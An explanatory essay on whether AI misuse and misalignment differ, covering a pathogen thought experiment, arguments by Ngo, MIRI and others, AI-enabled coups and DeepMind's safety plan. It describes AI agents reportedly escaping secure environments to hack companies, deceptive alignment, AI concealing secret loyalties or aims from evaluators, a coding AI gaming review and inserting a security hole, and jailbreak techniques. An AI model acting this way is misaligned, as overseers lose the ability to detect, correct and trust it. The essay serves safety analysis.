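# AI misuse and AI misalignment: does it matter whether humans or AI systems cause a catastrophe?

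## What misuse, misalignment and extinction mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) could help bring about a catastrophe in several ways, of which misuse and misalignment get the most attention. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or knowingly takes harmful actions, that its developer did not intend. Many researchers treat these as different problems, while others think the difference matters little once the harm is large enough. Nielsen (2025) argued in *ASI existential risk* that the underlying danger is the power that would come from artificial superintelligence (ASI, meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually any mental task). On this view, it is secondary whether people or runaway machines use that power.

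Misalignment is harder to picture than misuse. An AI system can have the wrong aim without anybody having programmed it in. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour as rules, and what a system learns can differ from what the developer intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes two ways this happens. First, the developer may reward a poor substitute for the real goal. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. Second, the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place;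 when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

An AI system can have an "aim" without having feelings, because the word here means whatever result the system's actions steer towards. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, complain that films have misled people about this by dwelling on conscious machines that decide to destroy humanity.

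Whether an AI system is misaligned also depends on whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues let this vary with the context, so misalignment can mean conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. An AI system that obeys a murderer is then aligned with its user and badly misaligned with everybody else. Judging alignment by the developer's intentions removes most of this ambiguity. But if a developer built a system to refuse such requests, and the system knowingly goes along with one anyway, the event is both misuse and misalignment. It then helps to ask about the source, meaning the person, AI system or process whose aims or failures start the chain of events leading to catastrophe. In this case the source is the murderer.

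Much harm happens without anyone having a harmful goal. A mistake occurs when an AI system causes harm that nobody wanted, without knowing that it will. For example, legal briefs have included AI-generated citations to court precedents that do not exist. Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault. The AI company Google DeepMind plans its safety work around the four categories of misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risk.

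All four look different depending on whether the AI system only answers questions or also acts. A chatbot that only answers questions is fairly close to an ordinary tool, because a person reads the answer and decides whether to act on it. An AI agent carries out long tasks by choosing and taking its own steps, such as running programs, sending messages, or handing parts of the job to other agents. No person then stands between the output and its effects, which removes a chance to notice that something is wrong. A would-be attacker also needs fewer skills and accomplices, and a misaligned system no longer has to persuade a person to do its work. Agents have already done serious things that nobody told them to do. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, reported that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, had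 got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

### One pathogen, four histories

Suppose that the same deadly pathogen gets out, in the same city, on the same day. Here are four histories that could lie behind it:

1. A terrorist orders an AI agent to obtain the pathogen and release it, and the agent does.
2. A company's AI agent, at work on something unrelated, has acquired an aim that its developer never intended, and people are in the way of it. The agent releases the pathogen. Nobody asked it to.
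3. An AI agent that manages a laboratory's stores takes the pathogen for a harmless sample and sends it out.
4. Several firms compete to sell laboratory agents. Each skips a safety check because the check costs weeks and the rivals have skipped it too. The pathogen gets out through the gap they have all left.

The race between firms partly overlaps with the other cases, because something still has to go wrong for the pathogen to escape, perhaps the same mix-up over samples that the agent in the storeroom makes. The case is structural because no firm could have fixed it alone. A firm that kept the check would have lost its customers to one that didn't, and the pathogen would have escaped from the competitor's laboratory instead.

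Published lists of AI risks would sort these histories in different ways. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), an early survey that was much broader than most, uses four headings, each matched to a kind of cause: malicious use (intentional), AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the AI system). Bengio and colleagues use three: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The table applies both lists to the pathogen and adds a fifth case that is hard to classify.

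| Case | 2023 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist orders the release | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| An agent releases the pathogen for its own ends | Rogue AIs | Malfunctions |
| An agent mistakes the pathogen for a harmless sample | Organisational risks | Malfunctions |
| Competing firms skip safety checks | AI race | No heading of its own |
| Someone sets an agent loose on purpose to undermine human control | Malicious use | Malfunctions |

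The race has no heading in the newer list because Bengio and colleagues keep "systemic risks" for the effects of wide use, such as lost jobs and weakened human autonomy. They do discuss the pressure to put speed ahead of safety, but as an obstacle to managing risks. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in yet another sense, for the danger of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

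The more telling disagreement is over how to classify an agent that someone sets loose on purpose. In 2023 an open-source project bypassed the safety filters of OpenAI's GPT-4, turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT and instructed it to "destroy humanity". The agent compiled research on nuclear weapons, posted some tweets and got no further. Hendrycks and colleagues classify this as malicious use, though their chapter on rogue AIs also discusses the risk of a bad actor giving an agent ambitious goals and too little supervision. Bengio and colleagues cover people who direct an AI system to undermine human control in their chapter on malfunctions, as one route to loss of control. That is hard to reconcile with their glossary, which defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. An agent that undermines human control because its user told it to is operating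 as that user intended.

A claim like "misuse is the larger danger" partly depends on who drew up the list of risks. Even a case that looks like pure misuse may have other causes. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate malicious use with an invented story about bioterrorism, in which the extremists succeed only because a company shared its model with approved researchers and the model then leaked.

### Extinction, takeover and catastrophes with survivors

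The example so far leaves open how many people the escaped pathogen kills. Extinction means the death of every human being. Writers more often use the broader term "existential risk". Vold and Harris found that most definitions of it also include outcomes such as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, the worldwide collapse of civilisation, or suffering on an astronomical scale. They found only one author who limited the term to extinction. Global catastrophes rank below existential risks because they affect fewer people, though perhaps just as severely, or affect everyone less severely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's examples of global catastrophes include a large-scale pandemic.

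A pandemic could be terrible and still fall far short of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99 percent of humanity would leave some eighty million people alive. Nielsen finds little comfort in such figures, since the survivors would face failed infrastructure and war, and might die of those. That is a serious point, but it describes a different path to extinction, which needs its own argument. Vold and Harris distinguish the two paths. A catastrophe can cause extinction directly, by killing everyone, which requires that it be able to reach everyone, or indirectly, by leaving conditions in which the survivors eventually die out. They cite nuclear war, which experts think is fairly unlikely to cause extinction and which, if it did, would more probably do so indirectly.

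Takeover is a separate outcome that need not kill anybody. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that surveillance, persuasion and autonomous weapons could let a few people rule without the millions of willing officials that past dictatorships needed, and that such a regime could survive the dictator's death. They count a permanent dystopia of this kind as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. "Loss of control" is often used to mean AI takeover, but it is a looser term. Bengio and colleagues use it for AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They report that experts who take the possibility seriously think the outcomes could be as severe as humanity's marginalisation,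 in which people would still be alive, or its extinction.

People often confuse these outcomes. Someone shows that a terrorist with a pathogen could hardly reach every island, and concludes that misuse is the lesser danger, though the argument doesn't address human takeover. Someone else shows that AI systems might come to control the world, then writes as though everyone would be dead, without explaining why the AI systems would kill them. Nielsen openly uses one term for everything from disasters that kill hundreds of millions to extinction, because the analysis of them overlaps. This is reasonable for that essay, but risky when comparing misuse with misalignment. The remark that the dead are equally dead, whatever killed them, has its full force only if nobody survives. Survivors' lives might depend a great deal on who or what had attacked them.

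### Four questions inside "functionally different"

People who say that misuse and misalignment are, or aren't, functionally different may be answering any of four questions: whether the result is the same, whether the steps that lead to it are the same, whether the same measures would prevent it, and whether the same parties would be to blame. Two people could disagree about the phrase "functionally different" and still agree on the answers to all four.

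In the pathogen example, an infected person is no better off for knowing who or what released the pathogen, but what happens after the release depends on the source. The agent that mixed up the samples will presumably help to contain the outbreak if its operator (the person or organisation giving it instructions) tells it to. The agent that released the pathogen for its own ends may sabotage the response or pretend to help. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast such agents with oil spills and nuclear contamination, which are hard to clean up but involve no one trying to stop the cleanup. A terrorist would resist too, so the important distinction here is between deliberate harm and accident, and misuse and misalignment both count as deliberate harm.

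For some time before the release, the terrorist's agent and the agent with its own ends might look much the same to an observer. Each obtains something it should not have, keeps quiet about it, and then releases it. But the two cases begin differently. A terrorist has to find a capable system, gain access to it and give it an order, and somebody might notice any of those steps. The misaligned agent already has access, and there is no order to notice. Its case begins in training, perhaps months earlier, when the developer teaches it something without knowing it. In the storeroom case there is nothing to hide, and the firms' race begins in ordinary meetings about release dates.

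Prevention also depends partly on the cause. Better monitoring for outbreaks, protective equipment and stockpiles of medicine would help against the pathogen whatever its source. Checking customers before giving them access to a powerful system might stop the terrorist, but would not stop an agent that acts without being asked. Making agents perfectly faithful to their operators would have prevented the release that nobody ordered, but not the terrorist's plan, because the terrorist's agent was already faithful. Careful testing might have caught the mix-up over samples. The competing firms would soon have abandoned such testing, since they all knowingly skipped a check, so they needed a rule that bound every one of them.

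The histories seem to differ most in who is to blame. The terrorist is a mass murderer. When an agent acts for its own ends, no human wanted the deaths, and attention turns to the developer that built it and the operator that gave it access. The storeroom mix-up looks like negligence, if it is anyone's fault, while each of the competing firms can truthfully say that its own restraint would have changed nothing. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues would make developers legally liable both when people put general-purpose AI to harmful use and when it fails to act as its users intend, because in either case the developer may be best placed to reduce the risk. Under such a rule, the same company could be liable for harm from the terrorist's order and from the agent's own scheme. If the pathogen killed everyone, there would be no court to hold anyone liable, and blame could help only beforehand, by making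 people more careful.

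## The case that the source of the catastrophe does not matter

There are at least four arguments that it makes no difference whether people or AI systems cause a catastrophe. They rest on different premises, and two of them rely on nearly opposite assumptions about what the AI can do, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest. They also concern different questions, since showing that the result would be the same leaves open whether the steps leading to it, the remedies or the blame would be the same.

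### The argument from outcome

YonatanK, a software developer with a graduate degree in applied moral and political philosophy, made the argument from outcome in a post on the online forum LessWrong titled "To the average human, controlled AI is just as lethal as 'misaligned' AI". Controlled AI here means AI that does what its owners want.

YonatanK argues that groups of people whom nobody currently regards as dangerous could use AI to kill on a huge scale, whereas most warnings about AI and extinction concern a system that escapes everyone's control. Automation gives these groups the means, in the form of new weapons. It also gives them a motive, because once machines can do the work, a large human population is of little use to whoever owns the machines. Once a group has wiped out its rivals, it has no competitors and can stop developing AI, avoiding the needless risk of going further.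 The killers needn't be suicidal, since their AI could supply them with a vaccine. YonatanK thinks that automation well short of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with a wide range of human-level abilities) might be enough. For anyone outside the winning group, then, the prospects are bad whether or not the AI stays under control.

YonatanK compares AI risk to the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945. Misalignment corresponds to the test igniting the atmosphere, as some had feared. Successful alignment corresponds to a bomb that works as intended and that someone then drops on your city. Anyone who thought about the bomb the day before the test should have foreseen that attack.

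Some readers took the post as an attempt to play down misalignment. YonatanK denied this, replying that the risks of misuse and misalignment add up and that the post was not meant to compare them. YonatanK argued that people tolerate the risk of misalignment because they expect everyone to share the rewards if things go well, and that they might feel differently if they thought the technology would probably kill them even when it worked. YonatanK also denied having said that nobody should care whether humans or AI systems cause a catastrophe, and explained that the difference is minor only for an average person's chances of survival.

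There are really two claims here, and a little algebra separates them. Let *m* be the chance that advanced AI turns out misaligned, *a* the chance that you die if it does, and *b* the chance that you die if it stays under its owners' control. Your overall chance of dying is then

*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*.

The risks add up so long as *b* is greater than zero. The claim that alignment makes no difference to your survival is much stronger, because it requires *a* and *b* to be equal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *m* is 50 percent, *a* is 90 percent and *b* is 10 percent. Your overall risk is 50 percent, and solving misalignment would cut it to 10 percent. Alignment therefore matters a great deal in this example, even though both dangers are real. YonatanK makes the stronger claim as well, and even calls the technology "guaranteed to be lethal for the average person", which would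 require *b* to be close to 100 percent.

It is hard to see why *b* would be so high. No longer needing workers removes one of the owners' reasons to keep them alive, but doesn't give the owners a reason to kill them. Mass murder would also be risky for the owners, especially if other states have similar weapons. The owners' motive is the weakest premise in the argument. Porter raised a different objection, that the humans might not stay in charge for long. If a superintelligence is part of the ruling group, it does nearly all the thinking behind the group's decisions, and the humans rule in name only. Weaker AI agents would tend to lead to superintelligence, because an agent has a use for the extra power. YonatanK's scenario avoids this only if the winners actually stop in time.

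Someone can compare a misaligned AI to a human dictator without believing that it would commit mass killings. *Why misaligned AGI won’t lead to mass killings* calls it doubtful that an AI would ever have more weapons than Russia, China or the United States. It also says that a misaligned AGI would be much like Kim Jong-Un for the people living under it.

All of this concerns the result for one ordinary victim. YonatanK's only suggestion for prevention is that people who fear misaligned AI and people who fear other humans should join forces to stop AI development early, which would deal with both dangers. The argument doesn't help choose among milder measures, and it doesn't address the questions about steps and blame.

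### The argument from process

The events that lead to the catastrophe might be alike too. Richard Ngo (2024) made this case, as a deliberate provocation, in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he had done at OpenAI. The other speakers at the event disagreed about how many types of AI risk there were, but all of them counted misuse and misalignment as separate types. Ngo suggested dropping the distinction.

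Ngo reasoned that misuse has so far meant using AI as a tool for harm. As AI systems become agents, misusing one comes to mean telling it to do something harmful by itself. The agent then works autonomously, as a misaligned agent would, so the two processes look identical in many ways "except for the very first bit". Ngo doubted that this initial difference should be the main way people categorize the dangers.

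Suppose an agent is breaking into an electricity company. It maps the network, steals an employee's password, copies itself to a second machine in case somebody shuts down the first, deletes the records of all this, and waits. An engineer who finds the copy can't tell whether a criminal gave the agent its goal or whether the goal emerged in training. Either way, she disconnects machines, changes passwords and looks for more copies. Such an agent was mostly a forecast when Ngo spoke in October 2024. The break-ins that Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in 2026 have made his premise about agents much easier to accept.

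Ngo proposed talking about misaligned coalitions instead of misuse and misalignment. These are groups of humans and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately, such as terrorist groups or law-breaking corporations. Either the humans or the AI systems might be in charge, and nobody might know which. Ngo argued that most technical and governance work can proceed without settling who is in charge. To support this, he cited pairs of similar technical problems, such as monitoring users and monitoring AI systems, and noted that policies suited to terrorists may be wrong for states.

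Ngo did want to distinguish coalitions by size. People who fear small coalitions worry that too many people will have access to AI, while those who fear large ones worry that too few people will control it. He feared that AI safety would split along these lines, with American Democrats on one side and Republicans on the other, and he wanted a way to describe the problem that both could use.

The new term concerns grabbing power, so it fits poorly with a terrorist who only wants to kill people. The word "illegitimate" is also hard to apply in some cases. For example, a president who acquires an obedient robot army under a law that parliament passed last week may have broken no rule.

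A more serious difficulty is that the person who gave the order is usually still around afterwards. Police can arrest him, a government can threaten him, or he can lose his nerve and call the agent off. A misaligned agent has no such person behind it, so nobody can end the operation by giving up. The difference shrinks if the criminal has told his agent to ignore later orders, as a determined one might. The engineer at the electricity company can safely ignore the source on the first afternoon, but the people deciding what to do next week probably can't.

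Ngo's argument is therefore mainly about the steps towards a catastrophe, and it is strongest on the middle ones. It also partly addresses prevention, since any defence that works by watching what agents do should work against both humans and AI systems. It leaves open whom to blame and what happens if a coalition wins, which could depend heavily on who inside it was in charge.

### The argument from lack of control

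Imagine that a would-be dictator builds a superintelligence to conquer the world, and it kills everyone, including him. Rob Bensinger, who helped to write MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to AI as an extinction threat from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a rule for such cases. He counts them as accidents, because it doesn't matter what you wanted to do with an AI if you are completely unable to achieve it. (They would be cases of misalignment and not mistakes in the narrow sense, since the AI would know what it was doing.)

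Bensinger keeps the distinction between developers who intended the harm and developers who didn't, which he thinks is a natural one. His rule only changes which group the failed dictator belongs to. Concluding that the source never matters requires the further premise that every builder would fail in the same way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of MIRI, defend that premise in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start from the fact that training can leave an AI with an aim its developer never intended, and nobody can rule this out by reading the billions of numbers that training adjusts. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) retells the book's comparison with evolution. Evolution favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, but it produced people who like sweet things, and they invented sucralose,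 a sweetener with no energy in it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's aim to end up similarly far from what its developers trained it for. They expect it to pursue that aim persistently and to be able to defeat anyone who got in the way.

MIRI distinguishes choosing a good goal for an AI from getting that goal into the AI, and developers would have to master both. MIRI thinks they are still far from being able to install any goal they choose, good or bad. If so, a dictator who trains a superintelligence to make him king and a charity that trains one to cure diseases would each get a machine with some strange aim that neither wanted. MIRI therefore thinks everyone dies whether a company, a military, a democracy or a dictatorship builds superintelligence, and on this view there is no point in making sure that the right people build it first.

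The argument is valid if control is impossible, so critics dispute that premise. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes, whereas AI companies have teams of them. Developers might also use present AI systems to help align the next ones. Even a misaligned superintelligence might fail to take over, because intelligence is not the same as power. Other AI systems could monitor it, and laboratories could make pathogens harder to steal. Kraus doesn't claim that any of this will work, only that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown that it won't. MIRI's research leadership, by contrast, puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments don't respond aggressively.

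Readers of *The Problem* on LessWrong argued over the related question of whether people will have time to practise on weaker AI systems. One critic expected that AI systems roughly as good as humans might exist for several years before vastly better ones, and thought that a three-year window would make AI takeover about three times less likely. A defender replied that however much you have learned from raising a small dragon, you have to be right the first time about one that can burn down your city, even if it takes a decade to grow instead of a day. The critic answered that small and large dragons might be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

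Neither side won that exchange, but the window also matters because AI systems would be both dangerous and more or less obedient throughout it, so it would matter a great deal who gave them orders. An AI that its owner can control only partly, but well enough to conquer a country, is much worse in a dictator's hands than in a charity's. The argument from lack of control does not cover such cases.

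Where the premise holds, the result and the steps after training are the same for every builder, and one measure, not building superintelligence, prevents all of it. But this applies only to superintelligence. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, writes that the solutions that make sense for superintelligence are quite different from those for AI-enabled bioterrorism, though they overlap somewhat. The argument also doesn't settle who is to blame. Many people would judge the dictator who set out to enslave people differently from the charity that set out to cure them, even if both had killed everyone.

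### Catastrophe without agency in the AI

Nick Bostrom's best-known thought experiment concerns an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It works out that people are made of usable matter and turns them into paperclips. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described three properties such an AI would need. The first is advanced capability, meaning that it beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, the ability to make and carry out plans using a model of the world. The third is strategic awareness, meaning that its model accurately shows what it could gain by having more power over people. An AI with all three is likely to seek power, since power helps with almost any goal.

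An essay written in response to Carlsmith keeps the capability in the AI and moves the rest into a human being. The reworked paperclip story goes like this:

1. Engineers build a system that is superb at organising paperclip production but cannot plan strategically and has no grasp of its own situation.
2. Someone who can do both of those things wants power. This person writes the plan, breaks it into steps that the system can carry out, and makes the decision whenever a step calls for judgement. The person also hides the operation and runs it on a larger and larger scale.
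3. Humanity permanently loses control of its future, or dies out, with the possible exception of the person responsible.

A more realistic case in the essay is an intelligence agency with an AI that is extraordinarily good at hacking and manipulation but never sets its own goals. Officers direct it to infiltrate foreign governments. They decide when to act, when to hide and how to respond to countermeasures, and the AI does the rest. Stuxnet, the computer program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, worked in a similar way on a small scale. It had no agency and depended on people who had spent years planning the attack.

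The conclusion is that a catastrophe requires capability, planning and awareness somewhere in the combination of people and machines, and it doesn't matter where. Ngo's view is similar but starts from nearly the opposite premise, that the AI acts autonomously even when a person is misusing it. In the reworked paperclip story the AI never acts autonomously, so the danger could come before anyone has built a true agent. The essay suggested that the gap between impressive performance and real strategic agency might be large. The argument is as sound as it was, but less urgent, because agents that hack into companies without being asked suggest that the gap is closing.

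One could object that the essay only redescribes Carlsmith's danger. The human and the AI together have all the properties on his list, so the combination is a power-seeking agent that includes a person. The essay replies that where the planning happens still matters in practice. People and AI systems that work together have to communicate, and others may notice. Police, treaties and access controls already exist for dealing with dangerous people, whereas preventing dangerous agency inside an AI is an unsolved technical problem. One person can also direct only so many systems at once, a limit that autonomous systems don't have.

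This is a good reply, but it defends the argument by listing ways in which the source does matter. The remaining claim is that a person with a capable tool could do as much damage as an agent acting alone. The essay itself accepts that the steps to catastrophe and the ways to prevent it differ between the two cases. The bottleneck also casts some doubt on whether the damage would be equal, because a plot that has to wait for one person's judgement at every turn may be too slow to defeat the whole world.

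### Testing the process argument on coups

If Ngo is right that misuse and misalignment differ only in the first step, a detailed misuse scenario should need very little rewriting to become a misalignment scenario. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) describes several misuse scenarios in which a small group, or even one person, uses advanced AI to seize control of a state. The report considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

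One scenario involves secretly loyal AI systems, which appear to serve the law and the public while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group. The head of an AI company might replace employees with AI systems that obey only him, and order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors. Eventually the military might buy robots run by these systems, which would pass every security test and later carry out a coup. He could do all this without any other human ever knowing about the secret loyalty. As MIRI recounts, a team at Anthropic has already demonstrated a primitive version of this concealment. The team gave an AI secret instructions in training, and the AI did not reveal them when evaluators tested it.

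Here is that scenario beside one in which the AI serves its own ends:

| Stage | Secretly loyal AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A company head orders the loyalty | Training produces an aim that nobody chose |
| Testing | The AI conceals its loyalty | The AI conceals its aim |
| Spread | It passes the loyalty to its successors | It passes the aim to its successors |
| Deployment | The military puts it in charge of weapons | The military puts it in charge of weapons |
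| Seizure of power | It uses the weapons for the company head | It uses the weapons for its own ends |
| Afterwards | The company head rules | The AI rules |

The middle of the table fits Ngo's description very well. Davidson draws the same parallel, saying that the coup scenarios mostly apply to AI takeover with little change. He suggests working out coup scenarios in detail to make takeover scenarios more concrete. He also finds that many of the same measures help against both, including audits for hidden aims, monitoring of AI systems, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. But the first and last rows of the table differ, and Davidson himself has compared how bad the two kinds of takeover would be.

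Other coups are harder to recast as AI takeovers. Forethought also describes AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. In one example, a head of state insists during a crisis with a rival power that robot soldiers obey him as commander-in-chief. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority. When he gives an illegal order, some of them obey. An audit would find no hidden aim, and most of the important steps happen in procurement meetings. Forethought's remedies are therefore political. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Using several suppliers might also make it harder for a misaligned AI to take over, but a rule about whom robot soldiers should obey would do little if they no longer obeyed people.

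Human plotters also respond to incentives in ways that a misaligned AI may not. Forethought expects that some leaders would think of seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, so safeguards could prevent the attempt by making it look hopeless. It adds that powerful people who don't know which of them will gain power have good reason to support protections against all of them. A company could hardly make such a bargain with an AI whose aims it hasn't discovered.

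Power may sometimes become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it, which leaves no one to deter. According to *New 80k problem profile*, a post about the work of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, some people worry most about a company head or head of state deliberately seizing power. Others worry more about economic forces that could empower a few people without their seeking it. Ngo's misaligned coalition doesn't fit the second case, because nobody in that case is trying to seize power.

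The concept works much better when a plotter is wrong about his own AI. Forethought thinks that coups are possible whether or not alignment succeeds. If developers have failed without realising it, someone might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal. The coup could well work until the AI systems took power for themselves. Until then, both the plotter and the public would believe that a human had taken over. He resembles Bensinger's failed dictator, except that he rules for a while first. Investigators trying to stop the coup could not reliably tell who was really in charge, and would do better to concentrate on taking away the coalition's weapons.

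## The case that misuse and misalignment need different technical defences

An engineer who finds an intruding AI agent on her network can disconnect it without knowing whether it is pursuing a person's goal or its own. But the company that built the agent had to choose its defences long before then, and that choice depended a good deal on whether it expected the threat to come from its users or from the model itself.

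Google DeepMind built its safety plans around this difference. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues group AI risks by the defences that work against them. They separate misuse from misalignment because they think handling a hostile person takes very different measures from handling a hostile AI.

### Who the adversary is

DeepMind uses the familiar definition of misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. Its definition of misuse also requires the user's harmful instructions to go against the developer's intent. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes and structural risks out of their plans. They expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe mistakes, and they think structural risks often call for new norms or institutions,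 which are hard for a developer to supply.

Both definitions depend on what the developer intended. In Forethought's coup scenario, a company head makes his AI systems secretly loyal to himself. He gives his orders as the developer, so it is hard to say that he acts against the developer's intent. He therefore seems to fall outside this definition of misuse, although he is plainly using AI to do harm. Most of DeepMind's misuse plan wouldn't stop him either, since he would be running it.

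Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" broadly. An AI system counts as knowing about a harm if the reason for the harm lies inside the system or its training, where someone could in principle find it. One tool for finding it is a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. By this test, a lending system that marks down applicants from a minority is misaligned, even though it isn't plotting anything. If an AI jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, it has only made a mistake, because the reason the joke went wrong lay outside the system.

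So "the AI is an adversary" describes only part of what DeepMind calls misalignment. Developers don't have to outwit a biased lending system, for example. Shah and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which an AI pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't want, and deliberately takes power away from people to achieve it. Such an AI can behave well whenever its developers test it. The argument for separate defences is strongest for deceptive alignment and gets weaker as the misalignment gets milder.

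Shah and colleagues also separate misuse from misalignment for a reason that doesn't depend on hostility. Misalignment is a property of the model, so developers can in principle find it by examining the model. To identify misuse, they have to look at how people use the model. A virologist and a terrorist might ask the same question about how a pathogen spreads and get the same answer, but only the terrorist's conversation would be misuse.

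Shah and colleagues acknowledge that misuse and misalignment can occur together. Their example is a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the model and let anyone who has them run it elsewhere. They would handle such a case mainly by combining defences against misuse with defences against misalignment. That seems right, though it may leave gaps. Strict limits on who can copy the weights would hinder the accomplice, whether a person or an AI recruited him. But staff watching for suspicious customers might miss him, since he could be an employee who has never asked the model for anything harmful.

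### DeepMind's plan against misuse

The plan starts with finding out whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards. Staff work out how a particular kind of criminal could use it to do severe harm, set a threshold of ability at which the model would make this significantly easier, and test whether the model reaches it. They can't ethically check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with the model's help, so they use substitutes, such as multiple-choice questions on how to make a pathogen. Testers need to put in about as much effort as a motivated criminal would. In one case, researchers improved a model's results on a cybersecurity benchmark up to 20-fold, partly by giving it tools and letting it reason step by step. If a model stays below the threshold despite this effort, the developer can argue that it doesn't need heavier safeguards yet.

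Developers train a model above the threshold to refuse harmful requests. They show it examples of harmful requests with harmless replies, or pairs of replies with the harmless one marked as better. The effect can be shallow, and Shah and colleagues cite evidence that most of it comes from changing the first few words of the model's reply. Users have found many ways round such training, known as jailbreaks, such as telling the model to play a character with no rules or hiding the harmful question inside a maths problem. Developers search for jailbreaks themselves, train the model to resist the ones they find, and search again, a process that may never end. Researchers have written over 9,000 papers on the similar problem of images that fool image-recognition systems, but anyone with full access to such a system can still fool it easily.

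More encouragingly, universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safety rules in general, have recently become harder to find. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used to find one in minutes, but needed several hours with a later generation of models. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

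A model without the dangerous ability would be better still. Developers could filter the relevant material out of the training data, but they would have to classify all of the data, which is expensive and error-prone. Other methods are meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, but researchers disagree about whether any of them erase it or only make it harder to bring out.

Since some harmful requests will get through, the developer also monitors users. Probes take little compute, so they can check every conversation and pass doubtful ones to a larger model or a human reviewer. If a conversation looks like misuse, the developer can end it, add a reminder that the model should probably refuse, or switch the user to a weaker model.

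Developers can also restrict who gets to use a dangerous ability. They might ask customers to prove their identity and say what they want the model for, much as banks vet their clients, and then check that later requests fit the stated purpose. But people can get round such rules. When banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split large sums into smaller ones, which lawmakers later made a crime. A patient terrorist could similarly split a weapons project into questions that each look innocent.

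Most of these safeguards fail if somebody steals the weights, because the thief can remove the refusals with some retraining and run the model without monitoring. The plan therefore limits how many people can access the weights without someone else's approval. Finally, a red team acts as attackers and tries to break through the safeguards. Because real criminals might put in much more effort, the red team gets advantages such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

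### DeepMind's plan against misalignment

To show how deceptive alignment could arise, Shah and colleagues imagine a company that trains an AI to write software and rewards it according to how many of its changes go into use. The AI learns to aim for getting its changes accepted instead of writing good code, and it takes shortcuts where human reviewers are unlikely to notice. Pleased with the results, the company gives the AI more permissions and less supervision. The AI then slips in a security hole that lets it release code without review.

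DeepMind's plan for misalignment begins with the quality of the feedback used to train the model, because the harm doesn't start with a customer's request. Reviewers can't reward good work if they can't recognise it, and this gets harder as AI systems become more capable than the people judging them. In one proposal, two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's work in front of a human judge. If one copy hides a subtle error, the other should point it out. Developers would use this better feedback to train the model. They would also search for unusual situations in which it might still behave badly, and train on those. In case the training fails, a second line of defence would limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, as a company might with an employee it doesn't fully trust.

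Shah and colleagues don't know how well this will work. They think current methods might be largely sufficient, but also that effective oversight of a superhuman AI might be impossible. The LessWrong essay *Alignment is not all you need* argues that society can meet most misuse threats with existing measures, such as those that stop bioterrorists today, whereas people have worked on misalignment for years without really knowing how to solve it. The record on jailbreaks suggests that this is too optimistic about safeguards inside the model, but the argument is more convincing for safeguards outside it. A terrorist who gets instructions from a jailbroken model may still need to order DNA, and most leading DNA manufacturers check their orders for dangerous pathogens.

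### Amodei's two kinds of misuse

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also gives each danger its own defences, but he divides the dangers differently. He starts with a thought experiment, quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO worries humanity may not be mature enough for advanced AI*, about a country of 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking ten times as fast as we do. His worries about such a country include "autonomy risks", "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power".

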